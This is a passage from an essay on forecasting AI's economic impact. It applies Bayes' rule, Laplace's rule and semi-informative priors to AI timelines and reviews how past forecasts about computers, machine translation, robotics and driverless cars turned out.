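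Most respondents expected substantial progress. The average economist gave a 61 percent chance to the moderate and rapid scenarios combined. But the median respondent in every group forecast economic growth of 2.5 percent a year, only slightly above the 2.0 percent that government agencies and private forecasters typically predict for the medium term. Respondents' reasons included slow adoption, an aging population and the record of earlier general-purpose technologies.

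When they assumed rapid progress, the experts as a whole forecast growth of around 4 percent, slightly above the economists' 3.5 percent. The experts also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of that drop, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists' forecasts varied much more under the rapid scenario than without it.

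These are cautious forecasts for a world in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks at no greater cost. Trammell and Korinek's model would give far higher growth if such machines could do all the work and firms used them. To forecast 3.5 percent growth, one has to believe that adoption would take decades, that important weak links would remain, or that governments would hold the technology back. The surveyed experts have never seen an economy with such machines, so their answers may lean too heavily on past growth rates.

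The experts disagreed mainly about the effects of highly capable AI, not its arrival, so better evidence about AI's abilities would not resolve most of their disagreement. Two economists could agree that robots will be able to work in any factory by 2030, while one expects growth to reach 4 percent and the other 30 percent.

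## How much a present limitation should move a forecast

Much of the dispute is about how much weight to give something machines cannot yet do. Probability theory offers a way to calculate that weight. The result depends on assumptions nobody can check in advance, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter.

### Bayes' rule

Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster revises a probability after an observation by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. Tom Davidson illustrates this with a red button in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a study for the American funder Open Philanthropy. Each press of the button has an 80 percent chance of making a popping sound if a hidden coin toss landed heads, and a 1 percent chance if it landed tails. Someone presses the button and hears nothing. The probability of silence was 20 percent under heads and 99 percent under tails, so the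 likelihood ratio is 20/99, or about 0.2. The odds on heads therefore fall from 1 to 1 to about 1 to 5, and the probability falls from 50 to 17 percent.

Now suppose that heads had meant only a 5 percent chance of a pop. Silence would then have been almost as likely under heads as under tails, so the probability of heads would have fallen only to 49 percent. An observation counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made it unlikely.

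### Thirty years and six years

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that transformative automation will arrive within 30 years, with each year equally likely if it does. She expects AI with broad abilities to be visible five years beforehand, but she currently sees only narrow systems.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that transformative automation will arrive within 30 years, with arrival equally likely in each year, and five years later she sees only narrow systems. The probability of that observation is 25/30 if transformation arrives within the 30 years and 1 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5/6, which lowers her probability of transformation within the original 30 years from 50 percent to about 45 percent.

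Another forecaster gives even odds on transformation within six years. With the same five-year warning, the narrowness of today's systems rules out every year but the sixth. The likelihood ratio is 1/6, so the probability falls from 50 percent to about 14 percent. Narrowness today is therefore strong evidence against transformation within a few years but only weak evidence against it within a few decades.

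The same thing happens within a single forecast. The first forecaster gives even odds of transformation within 30 years, which implies a 10 percent chance within six. After she has seen only narrow systems, the six-year chance drops to about 2 percent, while her 30-year figure barely changes.

These results depend heavily on the five-year warning. The table shows where a 50 percent forecast ends up with other warning times.

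| Warning time | Transformation within 6 years | Within 15 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 40% | 46% | 48% |
| 5 years | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| 10 years | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 20 years | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 30 years | 0% | 0% | 0% |

There is no agreed figure for the warning time. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 blog post, estimates a similar interval, the time from when AI could do 90 percent of office and other knowledge jobs to when it actually does half of them. It gives a 25 percent chance that this takes under three years and a 50 percent chance that it takes under ten. A three-year warning would lower the 30-year forecast to 47 percent, and a ten-year warning would lower it to 40 percent.

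How much today's narrowness should change someone's forecast therefore depends on how quickly they expect AI to spread. Someone who agrees with Brooks that a technology needs 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy should treat narrow systems as close to proof that no transformation will come within 30 years, while someone who expects AI to take only a few years to spread should barely change their forecast.

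Electricity is a better example of a long warning than people who cite it against the skeptics tend to notice. American factory productivity surged in 1919, 44 years after the arc lamps of 1875. A forecast in 1875 that no such surge would come within 30 years would have been correct, but extending it to 50 years would have made it wrong.

### Mistakes in counting the evidence

The example assumes that transformation is as likely next year as in the thirtieth year. Most people would put more of the probability late in the period, which makes narrowness even weaker evidence against transformation. If the chance in each year grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the first five years hold only 1/36 of the total probability, and the forecast falls from 50 percent to 49.

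Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. Ten robot failures like those Gordon listed are not independent, because if transformation is more than five years away, one would expect robots to fail at all ten tasks. After the first failure, the other nine therefore add almost nothing. Treating them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 5/6, would wrongly lower the forecast from 50 percent to 14 percent.

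Continued narrowness should lower a forecast of transformation as the deadline approaches. A forecaster who gave even odds in 2016 on transformation by 2046 would have dropped to 45 percent after accounting for how narrow systems were in 2016. If AI had still been just as narrow in 2026, she should have dropped to 33 percent, and after another such decade, to 14 percent.

If seeing only narrow systems is evidence against transformation, seeing broad ones must be evidence for it. The simple example goes too far by treating broad systems as proof that transformation is less than five years away, because slow diffusion or weak links could still hold the economy back. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance of seeing broad systems today even if no transformation follows within 30 years. Then seeing only narrow systems lowers the forecast from 50 percent to 48 percent, while seeing broad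 ones would raise it to about 63 percent.

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who asks whether the AI news of September 2026, sent back twenty years, would have looked to him like the beginning of a "Singularity," a period of runaway technological change. He answers yes, and adds "No backsies." This test can't show that the economy will change, since people in 2006 could have been wrong about what such news would mean, but it does stop a forecaster from raising the standard each time a machine meets it.

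Bayes' rule doesn't determine the starting probability, either. In the case with the five-year warning, someone who began at 10 percent instead of 50 would end up at 8.5 percent after seeing narrow systems. Two people who agree completely about the machines of 2016 can still make very different forecasts for 2046 because they started from different probabilities.

### Sixty years without success

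Another argument for doubt is how long researchers have been trying. The field of AI dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and one of its central aims was always to build a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. By 2016, researchers had tried for sixty years without building one.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this. It treats the chance of success as the same every year but unknown, with every value from 0 to 100 percent equally plausible at the start. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of success at some point in the next *m* years is

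m / (n + m + 1)

According to the philosopher John Norton, Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise by taking history to go back 5,000 years, or about 1.8 million mornings. The rule then gives a chance of about one in 1.8 million that the sun fails to rise tomorrow. For AI judged from 2016, *n* is 60 and a forecast to 2046 sets *m* at 30, so the chance of success by then is 30/91, or about 33 percent.

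So even a rule based only on past failures gives a one-in-three chance of success within 30 years. Davidson defines success as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money. That is an ability rather than an economic change. If wide use took another ten years, only 20 of the 30 years would count, and the chance would drop to 25 percent.

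Laplace's rule also assigns far too high a probability to things that have never happened. In 1956 it would have given AI a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent in the first ten. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, and gets a 50 percent chance that it would collapse within a year.

Another difficulty is that Laplace's rule gives different answers for different units of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and calculates a 67 percent chance of another quiet decade, while the other counts ten separate years and gets 52 percent. Sevilla and Erdil remove the discrepancy with a formula in which the chance of no event in the next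 *t* years, after *T* years without one, is T/(T + t). For AI judged from 2016, this formula also gives 33 percent, so the choice of unit hardly matters after sixty years. They warn that their version is as overconfident as Laplace's when there was good reason to expect a long wait.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's method deals with that problem. A prior is the probability one assigns before seeing the evidence, and his are "semi-informative" because they use a little background knowledge about how long ambitious research takes. He replaces Laplace's 50 percent chance of success in the first year with a much smaller number and then adjusts for the years of failure in much the same way. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the chance of success within *m* years after *n* failures becomes

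m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson looked at comparable undertakings to choose a better N. Eleven major scientific and technological achievements had taken a median of 75 years. About one in 170 notable mathematical conjectures had been resolved each year. Inventions that transformed work and society were so rare that he thought N should be above 130. He considered all these comparisons fairly weak and settled on 300, with a plausible range from 100 to 1,000.

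The table applies his formula to the 30 years after 2016. The last column shows the result if research had only just begun.

| Chance of success in the first year | Success within 30 years, after 60 years of failure | Success within 30 years, with no failures yet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 33% | 97% |
| 1/100 | 16% | 23% |
| 1/300 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.8% | 2.9% |

The sixty years of failure should greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected quick success, but barely change the forecast of someone who expected a long wait. A skeptic who puts the chance at 3 percent cannot justify that number by pointing to the failures, because they would have been nearly as skeptical before the failures happened. Davidson draws the same conclusion about his own lowest estimates.

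His overall figures are somewhat higher than this table suggests because, besides counting years, he counted each 1 percent increase in the total work done by AI researchers and, separately, in the computing power used for the largest system. Both were growing fast, so the coming years would contain more attempts by these measures than by the calendar alone. Combining the three measures, and allowing a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, gives about 11 percent by 2050.

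Neither Laplace's rule nor Davidson's method uses any information about what AI can do. In 2016, both would have given the same answer whether the best program in the world was a mediocre chess player or a competent lawyer. They also leave out how fast AI is improving, what physics allows and what theorists have proved about computation. Davidson intended his numbers as a starting point, to be adjusted for such evidence. When he ruled out success before the end of 2025, because the AI of 2021 was visibly not close, his figure for 2036 fell from 8.0 percent to 4.6 percent. As with the six-year forecast, ruling out the next few years lowers the probability a lot when the deadline is near.

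### Hanson's survey

The most natural way to add the missing information is to ask how far AI has come and how long that took. The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, put this to AI researchers he met between 2012 and 2017. Hanson had worked in AI himself from 1985 to 1993. He asked people with about twenty years in a field how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time, and whether progress was speeding up. His own guess was 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. Some of the answers were:

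| Field | Year of answer | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by analogy | 2012 | 5% | None noticed |
| Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | None noticed |
| Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | Not recorded |
| Robotic grasping | 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
| Language | 2016 | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| Robotics | 2016 | 5% | Faster in the last five years |

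A field that covers 5 percent of the distance in 20 years needs another 380 years at the same speed, and one that covers 10 percent needs 180. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated from each answer and found a median of 372 years from 2020.

AI Impacts, a research group, had asked a larger sample much the same question in 2016, and the median answer was only 36 years. The median was 142 years among the eight respondents with at least twenty years in their field, and 24 years among those with less than ten. Newcomers may have been too easily impressed, but the same pattern would appear if most of the progress had been recent, and 67 percent of the respondents said that progress was accelerating. In Hanson's survey, the last three people who commented on the pace, in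 2015 and 2016, all reported a recent acceleration.

The centuries come almost entirely from the assumption of constant speed. Suppose a field has covered 5 percent of the distance in its first 20 years:

| How the speed changes | Years still needed |
|---|---|
| Constant | 380 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 39 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 21 |

If the speed doubled every 20 years, the field would have advanced only about 40 percent further in its second decade than in its first, a difference a researcher looking back could easily miss. "No noticeable acceleration" is therefore compatible with both the 380-year and the 68-year estimates.

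There was also reason to expect the pace to change. Computing power per dollar grew several hundredfold during the twenty years that Hanson asked about. If every further 5 percent needed an increase of that size, the remaining 95 percent would take more computing than physics allows. Progress would therefore either speed up relative to computing or stop short of the goal, rather than continue steadily for 380 years. Because progress depends on computing, it could also slow down if growth in computing did.

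Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that researchers asked directly for a date said 30 or 40 years, while Hanson's question implied centuries. One of her explanations, which favors Hanson, is that people usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, and a question about past progress may correct for that. Another is that a few fast-moving fields might produce human-level AI without the rest. The 2016 survey weakens the case for a real conflict, because its direct question and its question about distance both gave a median of 36 years from 2020.

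Hanson still expects AGI to take until about 2150. In The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he recalls leaving graduate school in 1983 because impressive demonstrations had convinced him that human-level AI was near. He says that similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950 and that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain." That is as good a reason to distrust a researcher who says a field has come 5 percent of the way as it is to distrust excitement about a demonstration.

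The survey was much better at comparing fields than at predicting how fast they would advance. It put language well ahead of robotic grasping, and the next decade went the same way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. Eighteen months of results are weak evidence about the 2040s, but they are another reason not to assume a constant speed.

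### When a limit is strong evidence

A current limit can justify doubts about the distant future if we know its cause, if the cause will last, and if ongoing improvements do nothing to remove it. A medical trial that measures ten-year survival meets all three conditions, because it has to follow patients for ten years and better software won't shorten that.

Bayes' rule shows why such limits should lower a forecast more than a failed demonstration does. Suppose we would find a lasting obstacle to most physical work in half of the cases where no transformation comes within 30 years, and in a tenth of the cases where one does. Finding such an obstacle would then lower a forecast of 50 percent to 17 percent. The numbers are invented, but the forecast should still fall further here than in the earlier example, where it went from 50 percent to 45, because we should expect clumsy robots now whether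 or not transformation is coming, while a lasting obstacle is much less likely if it is.

Few of the limits that skeptics cited in the 2010s meet all three conditions. The need to custom-build AI applications had a known cause that did not last, as did the obstacle to small electric lamps. The limit Brooks described in robots' sense of touch comes closer to meeting them, because more computing and more video may do little to remove it, but nobody knows whether that limit will last.

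Astral Codex Ten names two things that might hold back language models. They may be unable to learn continuously on the job, even with notes and other workarounds, and a worldwide shortage of computing around 2028 could slow progress more than expected. Computing has been driving improvement, so the possible shortage is serious evidence about the early 2030s. It is much weaker evidence about 2045, because factories can be built in a few years. The learning problem could matter for longer, but nobody has shown that it results from anything more permanent than the way companies currently train their models.

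Even a permanent limit may affect only part of the economy. AI can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for ten years, which limits how fast it can prove that a drug prolongs life. But this doesn't affect whether AI can run a warehouse or an insurance office. A lasting limit is strong evidence against transformative automation only if it also creates a bottleneck for much of the economy.

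## What became of forecasts about computers and earlier AI

People have judged computers, and later AI, by their limits since the 1940s, although the most famous example is a legend. Enough time has passed to check which limits lasted and how well the people who pointed them out did as forecasters.

### The market for five computers

Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. In *Our Daily Bleg*, Shapiro, the editor of *The Yale Book of Quotations*, reports finding no source earlier than a 1981 collection of mistaken predictions. According to Bott's *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005), Watson's biographer Kevin Maney also doubts that he said it.

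The story probably grew out of what his son, Thomas Watson Jr., told IBM's stockholders in April 1953 about the 701, a computer for scientific calculation. He said IBM had taken the plans to about 20 likely customers, expecting five orders, and had received 18. The rent was $12,000 to $18,000 a month, according to IBM's archives as quoted in a mailing-list post by Chuck (2010). History of Computer Communications reports that IBM had doubled the rent to cover its costs without driving customers away. So IBM did underestimate demand, but only for one expensive machine on one sales trip.

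Some people did expect a country to need very few computers. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, the naturalist's grandson and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, thought it "very possible" that one machine could handle the whole country's problems (quoted in Sciencebase's *Predictive text*, 2015). Howard Aiken, who designed one of the first large American computers, said that one or two would be enough, but Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found that he was referring to only one special kind of use.

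### Why the pioneers expected so little demand

The historian Paul Ceruzzi explained the reasoning in WGBH's *Interview with Paul Ceruzzi, 1991*. ENIAC, the electronic computer unveiled at the University of Pennsylvania in 1946, filled a large room and needed a lot of power and cooling, but it was up to a thousand times faster than people with mechanical calculators. Ceruzzi said that one ENIAC, if it could be kept running for a week, would do about six months' work for every computing office in the United States. At that rate, a single machine could do 26 years of the country's calculations in one year, so a second seemed unnecessary.

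The arithmetic was correct, but it wrongly assumed that the amount of calculation people wanted was fixed. People wanted so little in 1946 partly because calculation was slow and expensive. Once it became cheap, they used it for work that nobody had counted because nobody had been paying clerks to do it.

The pioneers had other reasons to expect little demand for computers. Most were scientists used to expensive equipment that few people needed, such as observatories and wind tunnels. Businesses already did their accounts with punched-card machines, which seemed good enough. Programming required someone who understood both the problem and the electronics, and such people were so rare that mass-produced computers might have stood idle. That last objection was reasonable until programming languages and trained programmers removed much of the difficulty.

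The pioneers also thought of the computer as a machine for arithmetic. *To the First Generation*, a chapter of Ceruzzi's book *Reckoners*, describes how they realized only gradually, from 1946 on, that computers could process anything people could put into code, including text and business records. The mathematician Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that one simple machine, given the right instructions and enough memory, could do any computation that any other machine could. But speakers at the early computer conferences rarely cited him, and few attendees knew who he was.

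Turing's proof showed that no law ruled out much wider use of computers, roughly as Ohm's law had for the electric lamp, but it did not show that wider use would be practical. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that ENIAC could store only 200 decimal digits in its working memory, was hard to reprogram and was used mostly for military and atomic calculations. In practice it was a narrow system, regardless of what it could have done with unlimited memory.

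Aiken objected on practical grounds in 1955, saying he would find it an amazing coincidence if the same basic logic suited a machine for differential equations and a machine for department store bills. *Differential Equations and Department Stores* (Cook, 2021) explains that scientific work needed complicated processing of small amounts of data, while business needed simple processing of large amounts, so a machine built for one was a poor choice for the other. People often quote Aiken's remark without this context, as a blunder by someone who had not understood Turing. IBM sold separate computers for the two markets at the time. Aiken's engineering judgment held for about nine years, until IBM announced the System/360, a single family of machines for both markets, in 1964.

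### Expectations after 1950

Schnaars and Carvalho (2004), in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, reviewed what people published about computers from the mid-1940s to 1964. They concluded that experts failed to foresee the computer's importance only before 1950. Expectations soared after that, but so did sales, so many forecasts that would otherwise have looked foolish did not. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarizes their three phases as pessimism in the 1940s, wild optimism in the 1950s and realism from 1958.

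Sales are a generous test of a forecast, though, because companies bought computers before knowing whether they would be worth the money. In 1953 W. B. Worthington, a business systems specialist, warned that the first firm in each industry to computerize would "run rings around" its competitors. *We Have Never Been Digital*, also by Haigh and published in Communications of the ACM, reports that the first administrative computers almost always disappointed their owners. They needed more staff, took longer to get running and were less flexible than expected. American companies had nevertheless installed several thousand computers by 1958.

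Computers took much longer to affect national productivity. Growth in output per hour did not pick up until about 1995, nearly fifty years after ENIAC. A skeptic in 1946 who expected few computer sales and no surge in productivity growth within thirty years would have been completely wrong about sales but right about productivity.

Later forecasters got the importance of computers right but often missed how people would use them. Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, describes 1960s predictions of fax machines, instant credit checks and perhaps even pocket telephones. But the forecasters expected people to use terminals linked to a huge central computer, because they did not foresee how small and cheap processors would become.

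Those who did foresee home computers expected them roughly fifteen years too soon. In *The Computer Revolution*, written in the 1980s, Walker recalls that almost everyone in the industry had thought a ten-thousandfold fall in the price of computing would put a computer in every home. The price fell, and people could use the machines for writing, drawing and help with banking, but sales slowed dramatically after an initial burst. Census figures show that 8 percent of American households had a computer in 1984 and about half in 2000.

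### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated simple Russian sentences into English. Ten years later, the US agencies funding machine translation research asked a committee led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories whether the work was making progress. The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), is one of the most careful attempts to judge AI by its limits.

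Its main claim was that nobody had yet produced a useful machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that none was "in immediate prospect." In tests it cited, people who read Russian physics papers in raw machine translation were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Human editing narrowed the gap, but at Georgetown the edited translations took longer and cost more than ordinary human translations. The report also printed recent machine output next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and the older sentences were easier to read.

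Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls that last comparison unfair because the demonstration program only had to handle a small set of chosen sentences, while the later systems had to handle ordinary scientific articles. The objection is fair to the engineers, but the comparison was still useful to forecasters because it showed that success on selected sentences had been a poor guide to performance on real text.

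The committee did not rule out machine translation. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. He thought it was "anybody's guess" how soon, because a machine would have to understand what it was translating and nobody knew how to make one do that. The committee supported further research for its scientific value, not in the hope of better translations soon.

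How long the 1966 report's forecast about machine translation stayed right depends on the use. Useful translation in one narrow field came 11 years later, in 1977, when a Canadian system began translating weather bulletins, which have a small vocabulary and repeat the same phrases. Free translation of web pages arrived in 1997, 31 years after the report, and was good enough for someone who only wanted the gist. Translation of general text that most readers could use without an editor took about fifty years, arriving with neural networks in the second half of the 2010s.

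The committee's larger mistake was to consider only the American government's need for translated Russian documents. It found more translators than work, with none of the government's translation posts vacant. Hutchins faults it for ignoring commerce and industry. Like the computer pioneers, the committee also estimated demand at the prices of the time, and did not consider readers who would never pay a translator, such as someone trying to follow a foreign website.

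The committee was more accurate about tools for human translators. In tests by the West German armed forces, translators using ordinary dictionaries took on average 66 percent longer than those given a computer-made glossary for the text. The committee recommended more work on such aids, and translators later came to depend on them.

The report also affected the outcome it predicted. According to Hutchins, it ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and convinced the public that machine translation was hopeless, which the committee had not said. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower." Research revived in the 1980s. The report may therefore account for some of the fifty years, although the methods that finally worked also needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had in the 1970s.

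### Dreyfus and Lighthill

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers had misunderstood intelligence. Their programs applied explicit rules to separate facts. He thought people mostly see at once what matters in a situation, tolerate ambiguity and rely on skills they learned through having a body, and that they could not write most of this down as rules. He concluded that early successes on simple problems were no more a sign of progress toward the rest of intelligence than climbing a tree is a sign of progress toward the moon.

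Dreyfus set no date, because he thought the obstacle was one of principle. His remarks on chess became outdated soonest. In 1965 he wrote that programs could not yet play even at an amateur level, and in 1967 a program at MIT beat him. He replied, correctly, that he had been describing the programs of 1965. His doubts about everyday language and common sense held up much longer. No program could hold a sensible conversation on any subject a person chose until the large language models of the early 2020s, more than 55 years after his paper.

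Those models support half of his argument. Researchers who tried to write down common sense as rules never succeeded, much as he had predicted. But language models learn from text, run on ordinary digital computers and have no bodies. If he meant that no program on such a machine could capture common sense, he was wrong, and had mistaken a lasting weakness in one method for a limit on computers.

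The British mathematician James Lighthill reached a similar verdict in 1973, in a survey for the council that funded British science. He divided the field into advanced automation, computer models of the brain, and robot building, which was supposed to connect the other two. He expected the first two to do well over the next 25 years or so and the third to fade away. In a televised debate that year, he called the general-purpose robot a "mirage." Britain then cut most of its support for AI.

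Lighthill's main reason was the combinatorial explosion. If a robot has ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Programs had solved toy problems by searching, and he concluded that faster machines would not enable them to solve real ones.

Lighthill was right that the number of possibilities grows too fast for a program that tries them all. If each step of a plan allows ten actions, a ten-step plan has 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, versions. A program that has learned from experience which two actions are worth considering at each step has only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions to check. AlphaGo won at Go partly by using neural networks to pick out a few promising moves. Lighthill knew that programs needed such knowledge, but he thought people would have to supply it for each problem.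 In games, the obstacle he described lasted until programs could learn that knowledge themselves.

Robots have remained narrow for much longer. Brooks is still waiting for one that can get around almost any American home, and a general-purpose robot would have to do much more than that. Lighthill's best-known claim, about general-purpose robots, has held for 53 years. The explosion in the number of possible plans may not be the main obstacle, since Brooks blames the sense of touch.

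### Simon's twenty years

In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Simon was one of the founders of AI and later won the Nobel prize in economics. He was forecasting what machines would be able to do, not how much they would be used, and he expected people to keep working wherever they held a relative advantage over machines. But in 1985 no machine could clean a hotel room. Machines still can't do all the work people can, so the forecast is already at least 41 years late.

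An earlier prediction, about chess, missed by less. In the late 1950s Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, about forty years after the prediction, so progress took about four times as long as they had expected, even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, suggests why such confidence seemed reasonable. Mathematics and logic had long been considered among the mind's highest achievements, and a machine made of simple switches had mastered much of both within about a decade. Vision, grasping and walking seemed likely to be easier, since animals can do them. The pioneers judged how hard a task would be for machines by how hard it was for people. One exception was J. C. R. Licklider, who helped launch the field and thought human-level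 AI was inevitable but possibly hundreds of years away.

### Driving

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane asked which jobs computers would leave to people. They reasoned that computers follow rules, so people would keep the tasks whose rules nobody could state. One of their examples was a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver takes in a stream of sights and sounds and judges what other people are about to do, and Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine rules that could reproduce this. They described the difficulty as it stood at the time and did not predict when it would end.

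In 1995 a Mercedes fitted out by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns drove itself most of the way from Munich to Denmark and back, on highways and with a person ready to take over. The same year, a computer at Carnegie Mellon University steered a minivan for 98 percent of a trip across the United States while people worked the pedals. But in March 2004, the Pentagon's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one completed only a little over seven miles of the roughly 140-mile course.

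In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar 132-mile race. The table shows what happened next, with separate dates for demonstration, paid service and wide use.

| Stage | Year | Years after Levy and Murnane's book |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cars complete a course with moving traffic on a closed military base | 2007 | 3 |
| Google reveals that its cars have driven 140,000 miles, mostly on public roads, with a person ready to take over | 2010 | 6 |
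| A passenger rides alone on public streets, in a Google car without a steering wheel | 2015 | 11 |
| Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opens a paid driverless service to the public near Phoenix | 2020 | 16 |
| Driverless cars account for 1 percent of American driving | Not by early 2026 | More than 21 |

Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down the rules. Engineers got around this by training programs on recorded driving and labeled images, so much of the judgment came from examples. Levy and Murnane had made the same argument as Dreyfus, but theirs held for six to eleven years, while his held for more than fifty-five.

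In the next decade, optimists made the opposite mistake. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license in four and a half years. Ford promised in 2016 to put cars without steering wheels into a ride service by 2021. Also in 2016, Lyft's president predicted that most of the company's rides would be in self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk of Tesla expected a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The blog Observational Epidemiology (2017) quotes a column by Jim Hoagland describing visions of driverless cars and trucks that "rule the road," mostly within five to ten years.

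None of the promises with a deadline came true on time. Ford's partner in the project shut down in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, a year after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In 2018, Brooks predicted a much slower rollout, with specific dates, and his predictions were far more accurate.

In February 2026, Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu had reported 250,000 driverless rides a week the previous autumn. These businesses are real but tiny compared with ordinary driving. Even if Waymo's rides averaged ten miles, they would total about 200 million miles a year, less than a hundredth of one percent of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

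Waymo's safety record is good so far. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the company's first 56.7 million miles without a driver with human driving in the same cities. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The mileage is too low to show much about deaths, because Americans drive about 80 million miles for every person killed. The cars also make mistakes that few people would. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas.

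Safety is therefore no longer the most obvious reason why driverless cars are rare. To expand, Waymo has to buy and equip cars, map each city, get permission to operate, and run depots for charging and cleaning. This is the slow diffusion that Brooks and Narayanan describe, and it began only after the technical problem was largely solved, at least where Waymo operates.

### Possibility, timing and use

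A forecaster can be wrong about whether something is possible, when it will happen, or what people will do with it. The table sorts the cases by these three kinds of error.

| Forecast | Possibility | Timing | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country needs very few computers (1940s) | No claim | No claim | Wrong within about ten years |
| Dreyfus on common sense (1965) | Wrong, if he meant all digital computers | Right for more than 55 years | No claim |
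| Simon on all human work (1965) | Still open | At least 41 years too early | No claim |
| ALPAC on translation (1966) | Right | Right for about 50 years | Wrong about who would want it |
| Lighthill on general-purpose robots (1973) | Still open | Right for 53 years so far | No claim |
| Levy and Murnane on driving (2004) | No firm claim | Right for 6 to 11 years | Driverless cars still rare after 21 |
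| Promises of driverless cars (2015–2019) | Right | Several years too early at least | Adoption much slower than promised |

Nearly all the optimists' errors were about timing. Skeptics forecast poorly when they treated a weakness of current methods as a limit on all machines, and when they estimated demand from what people were already paying for. They forecast well when they claimed only that the methods of the day would not solve the problem soon.

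If each skeptical claim about AI in the table had been extended to thirty years, only the one about driving would have failed. Scientific translation still needed editors in 1996, no program could hold an ordinary conversation in 1995, and there was no general-purpose robot in 2003. This record is better than the example of the electric lamp would suggest, and it counts against dismissing such skepticism as shortsighted. But the claims held up mostly because of the reasons behind them. Yngve, Dreyfus and Lighthill could each explain why more of the same work would not be enough.

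Even a correct explanation of why machines failed at a task did not show how long they would keep failing. "Nobody can write down the rules" was true of language in 1965 and of driving in 2004, yet language took more than five times as long to solve. The pace of recent progress would have helped forecasters tell the two cases apart. Translation programs made little progress in the ten years before the ALPAC report, while the best robot car drove seven miles in March 2004 and 132 miles 19 months later.

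These cases are also famous, and forecasts often become famous because they were badly wrong or surprisingly right. Their error rate may therefore be quite different from that of ordinary forecasts. Researchers have measured the ordinary error rate by collecting large numbers of old predictions.

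## What systematic studies of old forecasts found

Electricity and computers show that a technology with few early uses can go on to transform the economy, but not how often this happens, because the comparison leaves out technologies that stayed limited.

### Technologies that disappointed

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that the next generation would have electricity too cheap to meter. Lorenz and Wright, in *When trying to predict the future, watch for 'dog poop'*, quote two forecasts from 1955 about nuclear power in the home. Robert Ferry, of a boiler makers' institute, said that a nuclear boiler could heat and cool a house and melt the snow on its driveway for six years on about $300 of fuel. Alex Lewyt, who ran a vacuum cleaner company, expected nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners in about ten years. Nuclear plants now supply roughly a tenth of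 the world's electricity, and electricity is still metered.

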